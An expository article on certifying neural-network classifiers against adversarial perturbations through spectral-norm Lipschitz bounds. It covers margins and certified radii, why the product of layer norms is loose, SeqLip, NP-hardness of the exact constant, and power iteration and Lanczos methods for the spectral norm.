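# Spectral norms of weight matrices and the certification of neural networks against adversarial perturbations

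## How does a bound on the spectral norm become a robustness certificate?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen to alter its answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the change can be too faint for a person to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images. They searched for the smallest change that would push a correctly classified image into another class, and found a barely visible one for every network and image they tried. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. When random noise made images of handwritten digits hard to read, a classifier still got about half of them right. Perturbations about sixteen times smaller, designed for that particular model, reduced its accuracy to zero.

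Many defences followed, but few remained effective. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe a recurring cycle in which researchers propose a defence and show that it withstands known attacks, then a stronger or better-tuned attack weakens it. A certificate is meant to end this cycle by proving that no perturbation smaller than a stated radius, whatever attack produces it, changes the predicted class of a given input. The largest radius for which the proof works is the certified radius. A certification method is sound if every input it certifies is robust. A certificate doesn't show that the prediction is correct. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate guarantees only that it makes the same mistake for all nearby images.

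"Nearby" here refers to Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every coordinate. A common test radius for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 36/255, or about 0.141, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker could reach this radius by changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps, or by changing all 3,072 values in the image by about two-thirds of a step each.

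### How far a network can stretch a distance

A feed-forward network turns an input vector $x$ into a vector of scores $F(x)$, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. It does so by alternating two operations. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, whose entries come from training, and then applies a simple function, the activation, to each entry of the result. The usual activation is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With $n$ matrices and ReLU written as $R$, the network is

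$$F(x) = W_n\,R(W_{n-1}\cdots R(W_2\,R(W_1x))).$$

Real networks usually also add a constant vector, the bias, after each multiplication. Biases affect the scores, but they cancel when we subtract a layer's outputs for two inputs, so we can ignore them here. We can also ignore the softmax function that often comes last and turns scores into probabilities, because it does not change the order of the scores.

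The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ such that

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\| \quad\text{for all } x, x'.$$

The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the smallest number such that moving the input by any distance moves the output by at most $L$ times that distance. Any larger number also satisfies this condition and is an upper bound on $L$.

For a matrix, the amplification depends on the direction of the vector it multiplies. Multiplying every vector of length 1 by a matrix produces an ellipsoid, and the lengths of its half-axes are the matrix's singular values. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, written $\|W\|$, and it is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. For example, the matrix with rows $(3, 0)$ and $(4, 5)$ stretches vectors along the diagonal $(1, 1)$ by a factor of about 6.71, vectors along $(1, -1)$ by about 2.24, and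 vectors in every other direction by a factor in between. Its spectral norm is therefore about 6.71, which is larger than any of its entries and can't be read directly from them.

That a layer $x \mapsto Wx + b$ has Lipschitz constant exactly $\|W\|$ takes one line:

$$\|(Wx+b)-(Wx'+b)\| = \|W(x-x')\| \le \|W\|\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Equality holds when the difference $x - x'$ points in the direction that $W$ stretches most, so no smaller constant works. The choice of distance greatly affects how hard the constant is to compute. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) describes the same method for other distances. If the size of a perturbation is its largest change in any one coordinate, the corresponding matrix norm is the largest sum of absolute values along a row, which takes very little computation. For Euclidean distance,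 the norm is the largest singular value, which has to be computed iteratively for a big matrix.

ReLU never increases the Euclidean distance between two vectors, because it never increases the difference in any coordinate. If two numbers are both positive, ReLU leaves their difference unchanged; if both are negative, it sends both to zero; if one is positive and the other negative, it raises the negative one to zero, which brings them closer. The Lipschitz constant of ReLU is therefore 1. Other activations have their own constants, which the literature has sometimes got wrong. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that the constant of the sigmoid, an older S-shaped activation, is 1/4, where earlier work had given 1. This error did not affect soundness, because it made the bound too large.

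What remains is to put layers together. If $f$ has constant $L_f$ and $g$ has constant $L_g$, then

$$\|g(f(x))-g(f(x'))\| \le L_g\,\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le L_g L_f\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Constants multiply under composition, or rather their product is an upper bound for the composite function. Repeating the step through the whole network, with a factor of 1 for every ReLU, gives

$$L \le \|W_1\|\cdot\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_n\|.$$

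This is the norm-product bound, which Szegedy and colleagues used to study how unstable a network could be in the same 2013 paper that named adversarial examples. They computed an upper bound for each of the eight weight layers of AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, and obtained 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. The product of these bounds is about 790,000, even without the network's normalisation layers. They noted that a small upper bound guarantees that there are no adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist. This matters because the product can lie far above the true constant, since multiplying the bounds assumes that every layer receives exactly the direction it stretches most.

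### From the margin to a radius

A Lipschitz bound limits how far the scores can move. To change the prediction, a perturbation must make some other class overtake the winner, and the distance it has to cover is the margin, the difference between the highest score and a competing one. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, put the two together. Let $y$ be the predicted class, $j$ a competitor and $m$ the margin between them at $x$. Add a perturbation $\delta$ and write $d = F(x+\delta) - F(x)$ for the resulting change in the score vector. The bound gives $\|d\| \le L\|\delta\|$. The margin changes by $d_y - d_j$, and two entries of a vector of length $\|d\|$ can differ by at most $\sqrt2\,\|d\|$, which happens when one falls and the other rises by the same amount and all other entries stay put. The new margin is therefore at least

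$$m - \sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|,$$

and it stays positive as long as

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

If $m$ is the margin over the runner-up, the margin over every other class is at least $m$, so the same radius covers them all. The right-hand side is the certified radius, and any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can replace $L$.

A cruder argument lets the winning score fall by $L\|\delta\|$ and the competitor rise by $L\|\delta\|$, which gives the smaller radius $m/(2L)$. The factor is $\sqrt2$ instead of 2 because the change in the output vector has length at most $L\|\delta\|$, so the two scores cannot both change by that much. With only two classes, a single score $f$ whose sign decides the class is enough, and the factor disappears. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) states the radius as $|f(x)|/K$, where $K$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of $f$, and uses certificates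 of this kind for networks of one to two billion parameters.

Suppose the margin is 3. If $L = 10$, the certified radius is $3/(1.414 \times 10)$, or about 0.212, which is above the 0.141 that researchers ask for on CIFAR-10. If $L = 1{,}000$, the radius is 0.0021, which is smaller than one step in a single colour value. With the AlexNet product as $L$, the radius would be less than three millionths.

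A sharper form treats each pair of classes separately. The score of class $j$ is the product of the last matrix's row $j$, written $w_j$, with the vector that enters the last layer. The margin between $y$ and $j$ is then the product of $w_y - w_j$ with that same vector, so the last layer can amplify a change in this margin by at most the length of the row difference. This gives a constant for the pair,

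$$L_{y,j} = \|w_y-w_j\|\cdot\|W_1\|\cdots\|W_{n-1}\|,$$

and the certified radius becomes the smallest value of $(F_y(x)-F_j(x))/L_{y,j}$ over all competitors $j$. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, call such a constant a margin Lipschitz constant. The refinement costs next to nothing, because the length of a single vector needs no iteration, and it can never do worse than the general formula, since $\|w_y-w_j\|$ is at most $\sqrt2\,\|W_n\|$.

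Pair constants can enlarge the certified radius substantially. Suppose the spectral norms of the layers before the last multiply to 5 and the last matrix has spectral norm 2, so that $L = 10$ as before. If the rows for the winner and the runner-up differ by a vector of length 1.2, their pair constant is 6, and the margin of 3 certifies a radius of 0.5 against the runner-up. Suppose a third class trails the winner by 4 but its row differs from the winner's by a vector of length 2.4. Its pair constant is 12 and its radius is 0.333, so it limits the certificate even though it trails by more. The certified radius is 0.333, compared with 0.212 from the general formula.

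These constants depend only on the weights, so they can be computed once, after training. Each certificate then requires one ordinary run of the network, a few subtractions and a comparison. Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images in 0.4 seconds this way. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each input and takes a vote, needed more than ten hours for the same images, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. Exact verification, which determines whether any perturbation within the radius succeeds against a given input, is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network.

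### Errors in the bound, and how to score a network

Because $L$ is in the denominator, overestimating it shrinks the certified radius. The certificate is still true, but the network may tolerate perturbations well beyond that radius. Underestimating $L$ makes the radius too large, so the certificate can be false. If the network in the example had a true constant of 20 and someone computed 10, the general formula would still return 0.212 when the argument supports only 0.106, and an adversarial perturbation might exist between those two radii. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, produced false certificates in an existing certifier by making it compute constants that were too low.

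Tsuzuku and colleagues lay out the places where a sound method loses ground as a chain of inequalities. With each constant taken to describe the change in the margin, it runs

$$\frac{m}{L_{\text{product}}} \le \frac{m}{L_{\text{true}}} \le \frac{m}{L_{\text{local}}} \le \text{smallest adversarial perturbation},$$

where $L_{\text{local}}$ is the network's worst amplification near the one input in question. The certificate sits at the far left and the quantity of real interest at the far right.

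Brau and colleagues point out that robustness and certifiability do not imply each other. A network trained on heavily distorted data may be hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. A linear classifier is trivially certifiable because the distance to its decision boundary has an exact formula, but its certified radii are tiny if its margins are small. A large margin is no evidence of robustness either. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a standard 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2 at one CIFAR-10 image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network whose layers cannot increase distances has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

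To compare networks, researchers fix a radius and report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified as robust at that radius. Some papers call it verified robust accuracy or certified robust accuracy. The measure includes correctness because a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but useless as a classifier. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of inputs that are classified correctly and are truly robust at that radius. Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on this share, because a better attack might succeed where that one failed.

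Leino and colleagues report accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255. A network with standard training classified 85.7% of the clean test images correctly and 31.9% under attack, but its certified accuracy was 0%, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 0% and 31.9%. Training a network with the certificate as part of its objective lowered clean accuracy to 77.0% but raised accuracy under attack to 69.2% and certified accuracy to 58.4%, which narrowed the uncertainty to eleven points. The standard network had no certified accuracy because the upper bound on its Lipschitz constant was 12 million, so a certificate at this radius would need a margin of roughly two million. The other network's bound was 15.8, which reduces the required margin to two or three.

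Getting from a set of weights to a useful radius involves three difficulties, which the common description of spectral norms as the bottleneck of certification conflates. The first is computing the norm of each layer. This takes substantial computation for a dense matrix with thousands of rows, and for a convolutional layer, where a small filter slides across an image, the matrix is impractically large to write out. The second is guaranteeing that the computed number is an upper bound. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that iterative methods approach the spectral norm either from below or from above, and only an approach from above suits a proof; the bound must also account for rounding in the computer's arithmetic. The third is combining the layers, because the product of their exact norms can still exceed the network's true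 Lipschitz constant by orders of magnitude.

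## Why does multiplying layer norms give a loose bound?

The norm-product bound needs only one norm per layer, and Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks. It equals the network's true Lipschitz constant only if every layer stretches the same perturbation by the largest factor it can. This usually doesn't happen, partly because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most. ReLU also turns neurons on and off depending on the input, and the combination of active neurons that would amplify a perturbation most may never occur. Two small networks show these effects separately.

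### Misaligned directions

Take a network with two inputs and ten layers, whose weight matrices alternate between

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix has spectral norm 3, so the norm product is $3^{10} = 59{,}049$. But $A$ triples only the first coordinate and $B$ only the second. Over ten layers each coordinate triples five times, growing by a factor of $3^5 = 243$. ReLU doesn't change this factor, because positive inputs pass through it unchanged. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 243, and the norm product is 243 times too large. A margin of 3 certifies a radius of 0.0087 with the true constant and 0.000036 with the product.

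The error compounds with depth. Every further pair of layers multiplies the true constant by 3 and the norm product by 9.

If the network had no activation functions, we could avoid the loose bound by multiplying the ten matrices together and computing the spectral norm of the product, which here is exactly 243. With ReLU between the layers, the equivalent matrix depends on which neurons are on.

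### Activation patterns that never occur

A ReLU neuron is on, with slope 1, when its input is positive. Otherwise it is off, with slope 0. The activation pattern at an input is the list of neurons that are on. Consider a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

For positive $x$ the first term is $x$ and the second is zero. For negative $x$ the first term is zero and the second contributes $-(-x) = x$. So $f(x) = x$ everywhere, and the Lipschitz constant is 1. The weight matrices are a column and a row, each with entries 1 and −1 and spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of their norms is 2.

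The bound is loose here because a slope of 2 would require both neurons to be on at the same input, and $x$ and $-x$ cannot both be positive. Misaligned directions do not contribute, since the output of the first matrix always lies along $(1,-1)$, the direction that the second matrix stretches most.

Many sharper methods don't account for this either. They use only the fact that ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1, and the identity function's slope does too. If we replace both ReLUs with the identity, the network becomes $x-(-x) = 2x$, whose Lipschitz constant is 2. A bound that holds for every activation with slopes between 0 and 1 must hold for this network too, so it can't be less than 2. This limit applies even to semidefinite bounds, which are otherwise much tighter than the norm product.

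Biases also help determine which patterns occur, although they do not affect the Lipschitz constant of any single layer. With a bias of 1 on each hidden neuron, the example becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Both neurons are now on for $x$ between −1 and 1, where the slope is 2. The same weights can thus give a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 or 2, so a valid bound that ignores the biases must be at least 2.

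In *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) introduce the term *formal Lipschitz constant* for what such methods estimate, which is the largest amplification over all activation patterns, including those that never occur. In the alternating network it equals the true constant, 243, so the error of the norm product comes entirely from misaligned directions. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ it is 2, the same as the norm product, so the impossible pattern accounts for the whole error.

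### An exact formula

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, put both effects into one formula. At almost every input, a small enough change turns no neuron on or off, so the network acts on it as a single matrix. Write $D_k$ for the diagonal matrix that has a 1 for every neuron of layer $k$ that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with $n$ weight matrices is

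$$L=\max\ \|W_n D_{n-1}W_{n-1}\cdots D_1W_1\|,$$

where the maximum runs over the activation patterns that occur on some region of inputs. To see why, draw a straight line between any two inputs. The line crosses finitely many regions, each with its own matrix, and on no piece of it can the output move by more than $L$ times the length of that piece. In the region with the largest norm, a small step in the most stretched direction reaches this limit, so no smaller constant works.

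If the maximum runs over all patterns, the formula gives the formal constant. Replacing the norm of the whole product with the product of the separate norms then gives the norm-product bound, because no $D_k$ has a norm above 1. Hence

$$L_{\text{true}}\le L_{\text{formal}}\le \|W_1\|\cdots\|W_n\|.$$

Scaman and Virmaux also work out when the norm product is exact. Let $v_k$ be the unit vector that $W_k$ stretches most, and $u_k$ the unit vector in the direction of $W_k v_k$. For the product to be exact, some input must produce an activation pattern that maps $u_k$ to $v_{k+1}$, up to sign, at every activation layer. ReLU can zero coordinates of $u_k$, but zeroing a nonzero coordinate would make the vector shorter than $v_{k+1}$. So $u_k$ and $v_{k+1}$ must be equal up to sign, and every neuron with a nonzero entry in $u_k$ must be on.

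When the two directions differ, turning neurons off can partly realign them. Let $u=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. With both neurons on, $u$ has no component along $v$. Turning the second neuron off changes $u$ to $(1,0)/\sqrt2$, whose component along $v$ is 1/2. This happens in the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$. The product of its layer norms is 2, but its slope is 0 where both neurons are on and 1 between $x=0$ and $x=1$, where only the first is on.

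### How much does each activation layer lose?

Suppose $u$ and $v$ are independent random directions in a layer with many neurons. The component of $u$ along $v$ is the sum of the products $u_iv_i$, and with all neurons on, the positive and negative products nearly cancel. The best pattern keeps only the neurons whose product is positive. The coordinates of a random direction in $N$ dimensions behave like independent normal variables divided by $\sqrt N$, and a standard normal variable has mean absolute value $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Half of the products are positive, so their sum approaches

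$$\tfrac12\cdot\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\cdot\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}=\frac1\pi\approx0.318.$$

Scaman and Virmaux conclude that each activation layer can lower the bound by a factor of about $\pi$. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers, so its norm product could be too large by a factor of about $\pi^4$, or 97.

This calculation assumes that the most stretched directions of neighbouring layers are independent, but Luo and colleagues note that in real networks they are not. It also assumes that the second-largest singular value of each matrix is negligible compared with the largest. Otherwise, a perturbation that misses the most stretched direction can still grow considerably along the next one. Scaman and Virmaux's theorem accounts for this by including the ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest. If the ratio is 0.1 in every layer, the guaranteed factor for random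 directions is 0.54 per activation layer instead of 0.32. If the ratio is 0.5, the theorem guarantees no improvement.

### SeqLip

The maximum over all patterns is hard to compute because the choices in different layers interact. SeqLip, the method that Scaman and Virmaux propose, handles one activation layer at a time. It starts from the singular value decomposition $W_k=U_k\Sigma_kV_k^\top$, in which $U_k$ and $V_k$ preserve lengths and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma_k$ contains the singular values. SeqLip splits each inner $\Sigma_k$ into two equal factors, $\Sigma_k^{1/2}\Sigma_k^{1/2}$, and assigns one to the activation layer before it and the other to the activation layer after it. The resulting bound is

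$$\prod_{k=1}^{n-1}\ \max_{D_k}\ \big\|\tilde\Sigma_{k+1}V_{k+1}^\top D_k\,U_k\tilde\Sigma_k\big\|,$$

where $\tilde\Sigma_k$ is the square root $\Sigma_k^{1/2}$ for inner layers and the full $\Sigma_k$ for the first and last. Each factor depends on the pattern of only one layer. The bound is never larger than the norm product and never smaller than the formal constant.

On the alternating network, SeqLip gives a bound of about 421, far tighter than the norm product of 59,049. The true constant is 243. Of the nine pairs of neighbouring matrices, the first and last each contribute a factor of 3 to the SeqLip bound, and the seven between them each contribute $\sqrt3$. On $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, SeqLip returns 2, no better than the norm product, because it allows both neurons to be on at once.

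In a layer of up to 20 neurons, a computer can try every pattern, since there are at most about a million. For larger layers, Scaman and Virmaux search for the best pattern by gradient ascent, which repeatedly makes small changes that increase the norm. This version, Greedy SeqLip, came within 1% of the exact SeqLip value wherever they could check. But a certificate cannot rely on its result, which is only an estimate of an upper bound because the search can stop before reaching the true maximum.

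### The gap in trained networks

Scaman and Virmaux tested the method on networks small enough to find the true Lipschitz constant almost exactly. They trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer to reproduce a smooth random function, then measured the slope on a fine grid of inputs.

| Layers | Norm product | SeqLip | Grid search | Product divided by grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
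| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

Between four and ten layers, the product of the layer norms grew almost 600-fold, while the Lipschitz constant measured by grid search grew less than threefold. SeqLip, which looks at two neighbouring layers at a time, lowered the ten-layer bound by a factor of about 8, but the result was still 144 times the measured constant.

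Larger networks have no such reference value. For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST handwritten digits, the norm product was 4.5 million and Greedy SeqLip gave 820,000, but no search found a slope steeper than 108. For AlexNet, Scaman and Virmaux obtained a norm product of $3.62\times10^7$, compared with about 790,000 from Szegedy and colleagues, who used different weights. Greedy SeqLip reduced the product to $5.45\times10^6$, but this result is approximate because the calculation kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer. Scaman and Virmaux left open whether these numbers were close to AlexNet's true constant or far above it.

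The question is hard to settle because every search gives only a lower bound on $L$, the largest slope over all inputs. Any search may miss a steeper region. With two inputs, a fine grid leaves little room for such a region, but for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values, even two grid points per value would require $2^{3072}$ evaluations. Other searches can miss much steeper regions. On the ten-layer network with two inputs, simulated annealing, a randomised search, found a slope of only 5.8, a third of what the grid search found.

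Adversarial attacks also give lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant of a margin. If an attack reduces a margin of $m$ to zero with a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$, the constant is at least $m/\varepsilon$, but a failed attack gives no upper bound. In the example from Brau and colleagues, a margin of 10.2 disappeared within a distance of about 0.07, so its constant is at least about 146.

The gap between the known upper and lower bounds varies greatly with the network's size and training. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) reports both bounds for small image classifiers trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights, to keep their Lipschitz constants reasonably low. For an 18-layer network on MNIST, the norm product was 343 and the empirical lower bound was 15.3. For an eight-layer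 network on CIFAR-10, they were 2,057 and 31.1. The norm products are therefore at most about 22 and 66 times the true constants.

Without such a penalty, the range can be very wide. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection without explicit regularisation. They took the steepest slope at 200,000 images as a lower bound, and the layer-by-layer upper bound was about 40 orders of magnitude higher. The upper bound was already around $10^{27}$ before training.

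ResNet50 also has skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. Luo and colleagues derive the standard bound for such a block, 1 plus the constant of the layers inside it, from a more general result on branching networks. This bound assumes the two contributions always point the same way. If the inner layers compute $-x/2$, the block returns $x/2$ and has constant 0.5, but the bound is 1.5. Across sixteen blocks whose inner layers each have constant 1, the bound would be $2^{16}$, or 65,536.

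Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is more accurate than the upper bound, at least for inputs similar to the data. In a classification problem with two input variables, the steepest slope at a training point was 136. Checking a million points spread densely over the whole input range raised this only to 144, while the norm product was 389. They also took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the steepest slopes for ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, and blended them into a million new images. The slopes at these blends were larger by less than a factor of two.

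This makes it likely, but does not prove, that most of the gap of 40 orders of magnitude comes from the upper bound being too high. An ImageNet input has 150,528 values, and a million blends cover almost none of that space, so a certificate cannot rely on the sampled slopes.

For networks with random weights, there is a proof that the true constant grows very slowly. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, study networks with one output and no biases, and choose the size of the random weights so that each hidden layer preserves the squared length of a vector on average. For $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden layers, they prove that the Lipschitz constant of a sufficiently wide network is, with high probability, within a constant factor of

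$$\sqrt{d\,\ln(e\,h)}.$$

Going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies this expression by only 1.8, but it multiplies the norm product by about 11,600. The ten-layer network has nine large square matrices between its hidden layers, and by a standard result of random-matrix theory, each has a spectral norm close to $2\sqrt2$, or 2.83. The gap therefore grows exponentially with depth even before training.

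The theorem requires the width to grow at least as fast as the sixth power of the depth, so it does not cover deep networks of ordinary width. It also does not describe trained networks. When Khromov and Singh trained small fully connected networks, the steepest slope at the training points increased 63-fold at a width of 256 and 40-fold at a width of 65,536.

### Why the exact constant is out of reach

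An efficient algorithm for the exact constant would settle the question, but Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing it is NP-hard, and so at least as hard as exact verification, even for networks with one hidden layer. Their proof uses a network that simply adds up its hidden neurons:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1\cdot x)+\cdots+\mathrm{ReLU}(w_m\cdot x).$$

At any input, the gradient of this function is the sum of the vectors $w_i$ of the neurons that are on. Its length is the steepest slope there. If the vectors are linearly independent, we can find an input for any combination of positive and negative values of $w_i\cdot x$, so every activation pattern occurs. The Lipschitz constant is then the greatest length we can get by choosing some of the vectors and adding them. With $\sigma_i=1$ for a chosen vector and 0 for the others,

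$$L^2=\max_{\sigma\in\{0,1\}^m}\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_iw_i\Big\|^2=\max_{\sigma\in\{0,1\}^m}\sigma^\top H\sigma,\qquad H_{ij}=w_i\cdot w_j.$$

The possible values of $\sigma$ are the corners of an $m$-dimensional cube. Maximising an expression of this kind over a cube is known to be NP-hard, so computing $L$ must be NP-hard as well.

Wang and colleagues point out the connection to Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. We can turn any graph into a network of this form by using one neuron per point and one input coordinate per edge. For an edge between points $i$ and $j$, the coordinate is 1 in $w_i$, −1 in $w_j$ and 0 in all other vectors. If we add the vectors of the points in one group, an edge's coordinate in the sum is 1 or −1 if the edge runs between the groups, and 0 otherwise. The squared length of the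 sum is therefore the number of edges between the groups. The vectors of all the points add up to zero, so they are not independent, but a tiny extra coordinate for each neuron fixes this without changing which cut is best.

For a triangle, the best division separates one point from the other two and cuts two edges, so the Lipschitz constant of the corresponding network is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, apart from the tiny correction. Its two weight matrices each have spectral norm $\sqrt3$, so the product of the norms is 3.

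NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst case, so good approximations may still be possible. For networks with one hidden layer and one output, Wang and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that overestimates the formal constant by a factor of at most $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about 1.25. An earlier hardness result for a related matrix norm implies that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP.

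The spectral norm of a single matrix is much easier to compute, although it too is the maximum of a quadratic expression. Its square is the largest value of $z^\top W^\top Wz$ over all vectors $z$ of length 1. These vectors form a sphere, where every local maximum of such an expression is also a global one, so a method that keeps improving its answer cannot get stuck at a lower maximum. On a cube, many corners can be local maxima, and the best one may be far from the others. Luo and colleagues state that classical algorithms take time proportional to $m^3$ for an $m\times m$ matrix. For a thousand rows this is on the order of a billion operations, while a layer of a thousand neurons has about $10^{301}$ activation patterns.

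## How is the spectral norm of a large dense matrix computed, and at what cost?

Algorithms for the spectral norm of a dense matrix differ in how much computation they need, how fast they converge, and whether they approach the norm from below or, as a certificate requires, from above. We use two matrices as examples. The first is the diagonal matrix diag(2, 1), whose spectral norm is 2. The second is 16,384 by 53,248, the size of the feed-forward matrices in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B, and has 872 million entries.

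### Computing every singular value

The most direct method is the singular value decomposition, which gives all the singular values, including the largest. *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning* (Delattre, 2025) gives the number of operations for a $p\times q$ matrix as on the order of $pq^2$, where $q$ is the shorter side. For the large example, $pq^2$ is 14 trillion, and the actual number of operations is a few times higher. Almost all of this work is spent computing the other 16,383 singular values, which a certificate doesn't need.

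No general formula gives the singular values of a large matrix in finitely many steps, so the software iterates here too. It stops when the remaining error is about the size of the computer's rounding errors, and the result can be slightly too high or too low.

### Power iteration

Power iteration computes only the largest singular value. It starts from a random unit vector $u$. Each step multiplies $u$ by $W$, records the length of the result as the current estimate, multiplies that result by $W^\top$, and rescales to length 1 to get the next $u$. This requires two matrix-vector products per step.

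On diag(2, 1), a step multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, apart from the rescaling. Starting in the direction (1, 1), the vector turns to (4, 1) and then to (16, 1). The estimates are

$$\frac{\sqrt5}{\sqrt2}\approx1.58,\qquad \frac{\sqrt{65}}{\sqrt{17}}\approx1.96,\qquad \frac{\sqrt{1025}}{\sqrt{257}}\approx1.997.$$

All three estimates are below 2. Power iteration cannot overestimate the spectral norm, because each estimate is the factor by which $W$ stretches one vector, and the spectral norm is the largest such factor over all vectors. Further steps reduce the error but don't turn the estimate into an upper bound.

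The speed of convergence depends on the ratio of the two largest singular values, $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$. We can split $u$ into perpendicular components, one for each singular value. Each step multiplies the component belonging to $\sigma_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$, so the size of the second component relative to the first is multiplied by $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$. The error of the estimate depends on the square of this relative size, so each step eventually multiplies the error by about $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^4$. For diag(2, 1) this factor is 1/16. If $\sigma_2$ is 99% of $\sigma_1$, it is 0.96, and each further correct digit takes about 57 steps. At 99.9%, each digit takes about 575.

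Close singular values delay only the later digits, though. Even a vector that lies entirely along the second direction gives the estimate $\sigma_2$, which in the 99% case is just 1% too low. Kuczyński and Woźniakowski (1992), in *Estimating the Largest Eigenvalue by the Power and Lanczos Algorithms with a Random Start*, used this to prove an error bound that does not involve the gap at all. Martinsson and Tropp (2020), in *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra*, state it for the largest eigenvalue of $W^\top W$, which is the square of the spectral norm. After $q$ steps from a random start with $n$ coordinates, the expected relative error is at most

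$$0.871\,\frac{\ln n}{q-1}.$$

If we start on the shorter side of the large matrix, where $n = 16{,}384$, we need at most 847 steps to bring the expected error below 1%, whatever the singular values are.

The logarithm comes from the random start. On average, only $1/n$ of the squared length of a random vector lies along the direction that the matrix stretches most, and the iteration must amplify this share before the estimate is useful. The share can be far below average, but *A Note On Estimating the Spectral Norm of A Matrix Efficiently* (2011) proves that it is less than $\delta/n$ with probability at most $2.64\,\delta^{1/3}$, so the chance of a share a million times below average is at most 2.64%. According to Martinsson and Tropp, any method that uses only matrix–vector products may need on the order of $\ln n$ of them before it produces a useful estimate.

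### The Lanczos method

Power iteration keeps only the latest vector, while the Lanczos method finds the linear combination of $u$, $W^\top Wu$, $(W^\top W)^2u$ and so on that $W$ stretches by the largest factor. For $W = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ and $u = (1, 1)$, the second estimate is exactly 2, the spectral norm, because $u$ and $W^\top Wu = (4, 1)$ span the plane. In general, the estimate approaches the norm from below, because it is the factor by which $W$ stretches one particular vector.

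The Lanczos method converges much faster than power iteration and needs nearly the same computation per step. Kuczyński and Woźniakowski's bound on the expected error after $q$ steps becomes $2.575\,(\ln n/(q-1))^2$, which for the large matrix falls below 1% after 157 steps instead of 847. (This error is relative to the difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues, so the error relative to the largest is no greater.) If the largest eigenvalue exceeds the second by a fraction $\gamma$ of its value, the guaranteed error is multiplied by $e^{-2\sqrt\gamma}$ at each step, compared with $e^{-\gamma}$ for power iteration. With $\gamma = 0.01$, these factors are 0.82 and 0.99. The dependence on $n$ remains, and *Uniform Error Estimates for the Lanczos Method* (2020) reports later lower bounds proving that it is necessary.

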